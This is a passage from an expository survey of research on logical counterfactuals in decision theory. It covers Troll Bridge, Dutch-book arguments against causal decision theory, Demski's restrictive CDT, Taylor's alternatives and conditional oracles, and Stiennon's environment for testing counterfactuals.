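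Paul Christiano was not convinced that the proof works for logical inductors. He suggested asking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski thought that such a trader would be ruined as soon as crossing was proved to be bad, at least in an inductor that raises a statement's probability to 100% once it is proved.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (Diffractor, 2018) works through this case with payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. In a standard logical inductor, traders can bet without limit on a sentence that has a proof, since they can't lose, so they can outbid a trader who favors crossing, however rich it is. Diffractor therefore capped the size of each trade. A rich "enforcer" trader then buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price drops below 51 cents, which keeps crossing more attractive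 than staying. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer stop the agent from crossing, so the first step toward applying Löb's theorem fails and no such proof turns up.

The capped market is no longer a logical inductor by the strict definition, though Diffractor found that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper. The result also rests on an unproved conjecture that a gambler playing at unfavorable odds will almost never catch up with a much richer opponent. Diffractor called the solution "horribly hacky". Demski later objected that it works only because the agent's beliefs follow logic loosely, and that the agent would stop crossing if someone improved its reasoning by making those beliefs follow logic more closely.

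### The bets against separate counterfactuals

By 2021 Demski preferred a different solution to Troll Bridge, one that uses the counterfactuals he had proposed to do without in 2017. By then he also had an argument that limits what these counterfactuals can be. Suppose an agent uses counterfactual expectations to choose and conditional expectations to bet at other times. If the two differ for an action it might take, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept and that together are sure to lose it money.

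Demski's first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent that picks a city with even odds gives itself a 50% chance of survival even though Death foresees its choice. As it chooses, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts. After acting, it returns to its ordinary beliefs, under which it is sure to die, so it sells its claim to the 3 for 0.5 and loses 0.5 overall.

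In a more rigorous version, Demski moved the first bet to before the decision. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet on staying in Damascus. The agent receives 5 if it stays and dies, and pays 5 if it stays and survives. The bet is void if it flees. Beforehand, the agent thinks it has an even chance of staying and is certain it will die if it stays, so it values the bet at 2.5 and buys it for 2. While choosing, it gives itself an even chance of surviving in either city. The bet is then worth nothing to it whether it stays or flees, so it accepts when the bookmaker offers 1 to take the bet back. The agent has lost 1 whatever it does, and it learned nothing between the two deals.

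The same method works for any action a that the agent might take. Write cdt(a) for the counterfactual expectation of utility and edt(a) for the conditional one. If cdt(a) is larger, the bet pays cdt(a) − U when the agent does a, where U is the utility it actually gets. If edt(a) is larger, the bet pays U − cdt(a). Before the decision, the agent values the bet at

P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

and during the decision it values the bet at zero. The bookmaker can therefore sell the bet for anything less than the first amount and buy it back for a smaller positive sum.

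Diffractor objected that bets can change the problem. If an agent goes left unless a cosmic ray damages it, but a bookmaker has to pay it to go right, then going right is no longer a sign of damage. Demski answered with an example that uses very small bets. The chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, and the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a claim to 2 units if it goes right because of a ray. The claim is worth two millionths. While deciding, the agent regards the ray as unrelated to going right, so it sells the claim for a tenth of a millionth. It loses 0.9 millionths, which is too little to affect which way it goes.

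A more serious limit is that the loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely, and disappears if the agent is certain not to take it. A causal decision theorist can say that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem knows it will take both boxes, so no one can exploit its opinion about taking only one. Demski accepted that the argument does not apply to this agent. He replied that CDT is meant to advise all sorts of agents, including those unsure what they will do, and that most real agents are unsure.

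Philosophers have published similar arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and can't remember waking before. There is now a Dutch book against a CDT agent whether it gives heads a probability of one third or one half on waking. The paper attributes this to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect its choice.

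Demski's argument applies not only to ordinary CDT but to any theory that scores actions by counterfactuals, including logical ones. His 2017 theorem implies that conditional expectations favor taking both boxes when a predictor knows less about the agent's choice than the agent does. An agent whose logical counterfactuals favor taking one box is therefore vulnerable to the same bets.

### Crossing with two sets of expectations

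The Dutch book argument shows that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but not that an agent should calculate one from the other. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses this distinction to let an agent cross the bridge.

Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it takes the action with the higher one. The earlier proof that crossing yields −10 fails for this agent. If there were such a proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, because counterfactual expectations don't have to follow proofs. The agent would then cross for that reason, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the agent would get 10. Since a proof that crossing is bad would not make crossing bad, Löb's theorem no longer applies and there is no such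 proof. The conditional expectation therefore stays at 10 too, and a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

Eisenstat had long presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in this broad sense. Demski resisted because he could not see what the correct logical counterfactuals were supposed to be. He changed his mind by thinking about probability theory. Its axioms let people disagree about the chance of rain but require the chances of rain and no rain to add up to one. On this view, counterfactuals are subjective too, and a theory of them needs only a few rules of coherence.

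A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that such an agent would have to keep believing that crossing is worth 10 even after seeing a proof that it isn't, and wondered how anyone could trust its other counterfactuals. Demski answered that this was "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge". He thought that any solution needs something similar, because an agent whose expectations always follow proofs will be misled by this one. An agent that has safely crossed many such bridges can also have good evidence for its counterfactuals.

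The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thought this version was no longer a dilemma. In his view, not crossing would be right, because EDT agents never cross and the troll would punish all other agents for not reasoning like them. Another reader tried to rebuild the proof inside the logic that governs the counterfactuals. The reply was that this fails if that logic is weak enough. Demski planned to use such a logic, but that means he could add only a few rules to it.

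### Permissive and restrictive counterfactuals

The weakest theory Demski considered is permissive CDT. Its central rule is that if B happens, and A would happen if B did, then A happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. The agent has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. Forced exploration would sooner or later make it press a button that destroys the world. Instead, it experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

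Permissive CDT crosses the bridge, but Demski rejected it because it lets an agent keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which exposes the agent to the Dutch book. He illustrated this with a repeated game in which the small box holds $1 and the large one holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresees one-boxing. The agent uses a logical inductor, whose traders bet on the physical hypothesis, that the contents of the large box don't depend on the agent's choice, and the logical hypothesis, that they do. Suppose the agent starts a round thinking it is equally likely to take one box or both, and then takes one.

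| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis, before the choice | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |
| Physical hypothesis, after the agent one-boxes | $10 | $11 |

If the physical hypothesis dominates the market, traders who back the logical hypothesis make no profit, even though the agent receives $10 as that hypothesis predicted. A trader who bought the one-boxing share at $5 gains $5, but the same trader sold the two-boxing share at $6 and loses $5 when its price rises to $11. The price rises because, under the physical hypothesis, the large box was full and the agent could have had an extra dollar by taking both boxes. No one ever observes what two-boxing would have paid in that round, so the price can stay wrong forever.

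Conditional bets would solve this, because the bet on two-boxing would be void and the trader would keep its $5. But ordinary conditional probabilities bring back the Troll Bridge problem, because they have to agree with what has been proved.

Demski therefore wanted a theory in between, which he called restrictive CDT. Its rules should be strong enough to bring counterfactual and conditional expectations together in the long run, at least where the agent gets good feedback, but too weak to make counterfactuals follow every proof. One could add rules to the permissive theory, or treat a conditional bet as a basic contract, with its own price and a refund if the condition fails. Under the usual formula for conditional probability, a proof that B implies A forces the probability of A given B to 1. The price of a basic contract would not have to move, because a trader who bet on the proof would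 profit only if B actually happened and A followed. This second approach gives up the usual formula even where it works, which Demski acknowledged was radical. He also expected the agent to need a chicken rule again.

He had built neither version. In 2021 he described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", provided that the mathematics worked out, and gave a long list of what was missing: the rules themselves, proofs of what such agents would learn, and proofs that they would not want to rewrite themselves. He also suggested that human overseers could help an AI system with counterfactuals, since a person can sometimes tell it what would have happened if it had taken a different action.

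None of these proposals is updateless, and Demski said that they do not handle counterfactual mugging. He divided decision theory into three parts. A theory of counterfactuals would deal with Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem, Death in Damascus and Troll Bridge. Updateless reasoning about logic would deal with counterfactual mugging, the scandal letter and the transparent boxes, and a theory of many agents would cover the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In 2017 he had wanted the other tools to replace counterfactuals. Now he gave counterfactuals a separate role, though a smaller one than many theorists had hoped for. His 2025 work with colleagues on updateless agents went back to ordinary conditional probabilities.

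### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor argued in 2020 that agents can do without logical counterfactuals. She imagined a robot that knows its source code is A, takes action X, and still believes it could have taken Y, although A can only output X.

One of her alternatives is that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot was unsure what it would do, it could consider statements such as "if I take Y, then Q will follow" and choose on that basis. Once it knows that it took X, it has no further use for those statements. The main attraction of this view is that it needs no impossible worlds. Its drawback, as Taylor pointed out, is that an observer who already knows what the robot will do cannot judge whether it chose well. The robot also needs something like a chicken rule to avoid misleading proofs, and that makes it vulnerable to the troll. Demski thinks it is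 a mistake to reason about an action as if it were new information. If an agent has a proof that crossing is bad and then supposes that it crosses, it has to conclude that something bad happens.

Taylor had come to prefer her other alternative, that the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and it would have seen B when it looked. The imagined world is then consistent. A proof that A outputs X doesn't stop the robot from considering Y, so it no longer needs a chicken rule.

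Demski objected that a world in which the agent has different code may differ in other ways that matter. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs may exist mostly in strange worlds where going right gives 100, and the agent would then go right for a reason that doesn't apply in its own world. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to suppose that a program built to choose the best option chooses the worse one. She granted that her idea was not yet a full theory, and that a troll could punish some ways of imagining the alternative code.

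### Oracles for conditional questions

Taylor had earlier found a way to solve the five-and-ten problem using conditional probabilities without exploration. The solution extends the reflective oracle, which correctly answers questions about programs that consult it. A conditional oracle also answers questions of the form "given that this program returns 1, does that one return 1 with probability greater than p?" If the condition never holds, any answer counts as correct, so the oracle could still tell an agent sure to take the $5 that the $10 is worthless.

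Taylor noticed that this bad outcome is extremely unstable. If the agent had any chance of taking the $10, the oracle would have to give the right answer about it. She therefore considered oracles that are slightly wrong and give every possible set of answers some positive probability, then let the errors shrink to zero. She accepted only oracles that are limits of this process, and proved that such oracles exist. Near the limit, taking the $10 always does better than taking the $5, and this remains true at the limit. The agent therefore takes the $10 with certainty. Any counterfactuals here are situations in which the oracle is very slightly wrong and the agent rarely makes a mistake.

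Taylor soon found a flaw that appears when a decision has several stages. Suppose a first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second agent may choose 1/2, because in the nearly correct situations the first agent is more likely to take 0 if the second would choose 1. The first agent's senseless threat to take 0 can affect the result even though the probability of its being carried out is zero. The method also depends on an idealized device, and one commenter was wary of basing a decision theory on a black box.

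### Judging counterfactuals by their results

Nisan Stiennon asked how to tell whether an agent's counterfactuals are good. In his *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the agent states what it expects from every action. The environment then takes the action with the highest expected utility under these forecasts, except on rare occasions when it picks an action at random. Stiennon scores the agent on the utility it gets and on the accuracy of its forecast for the action taken. The other forecasts can't be checked directly, but bad ones lead to bad choices.

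To find good forecasts, an agent has to decide what to hold fixed. In *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, Stiennon gives the example of a person who guesses heads before a coin lands tails. If the person had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But one could also hold fixed that the guess was wrong, and conclude that the coin would have landed heads. Stiennon calls any such choice of what to hold fixed a thin counterfactual. A thick counterfactual also requires a reason to prefer one choice to the others. Knowledge of causes provides that reason for coins, but no one has a formal account of it for mathematical facts.

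Stiennon's answer was to let the agent choose the thin counterfactual that gives it the highest expected utility according to its prior, so it needs no theory of which counterfactuals are correct. He proved that this agent does as well as any agent can in his environment. Its forecast for the action taken is also nearly always close to the truth. If it explores one time in 10,000, the error is below 4% of the maximum utility at least 99% of the time.

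The proof works because utility in this environment depends only on the action and a hidden state of the world, not on why the agent acted. That rules out the troll, whose response depends only on the agent's reason for crossing. Stiennon expected that his agent would not cross if a troll were added. He suspected that an agent could get across by exploring at every step of a logical inductor's reasoning, so that if the troll punishes exploration at one step, exploration at the previous step succeeds, but he had not worked this out. Stiennon's original agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.
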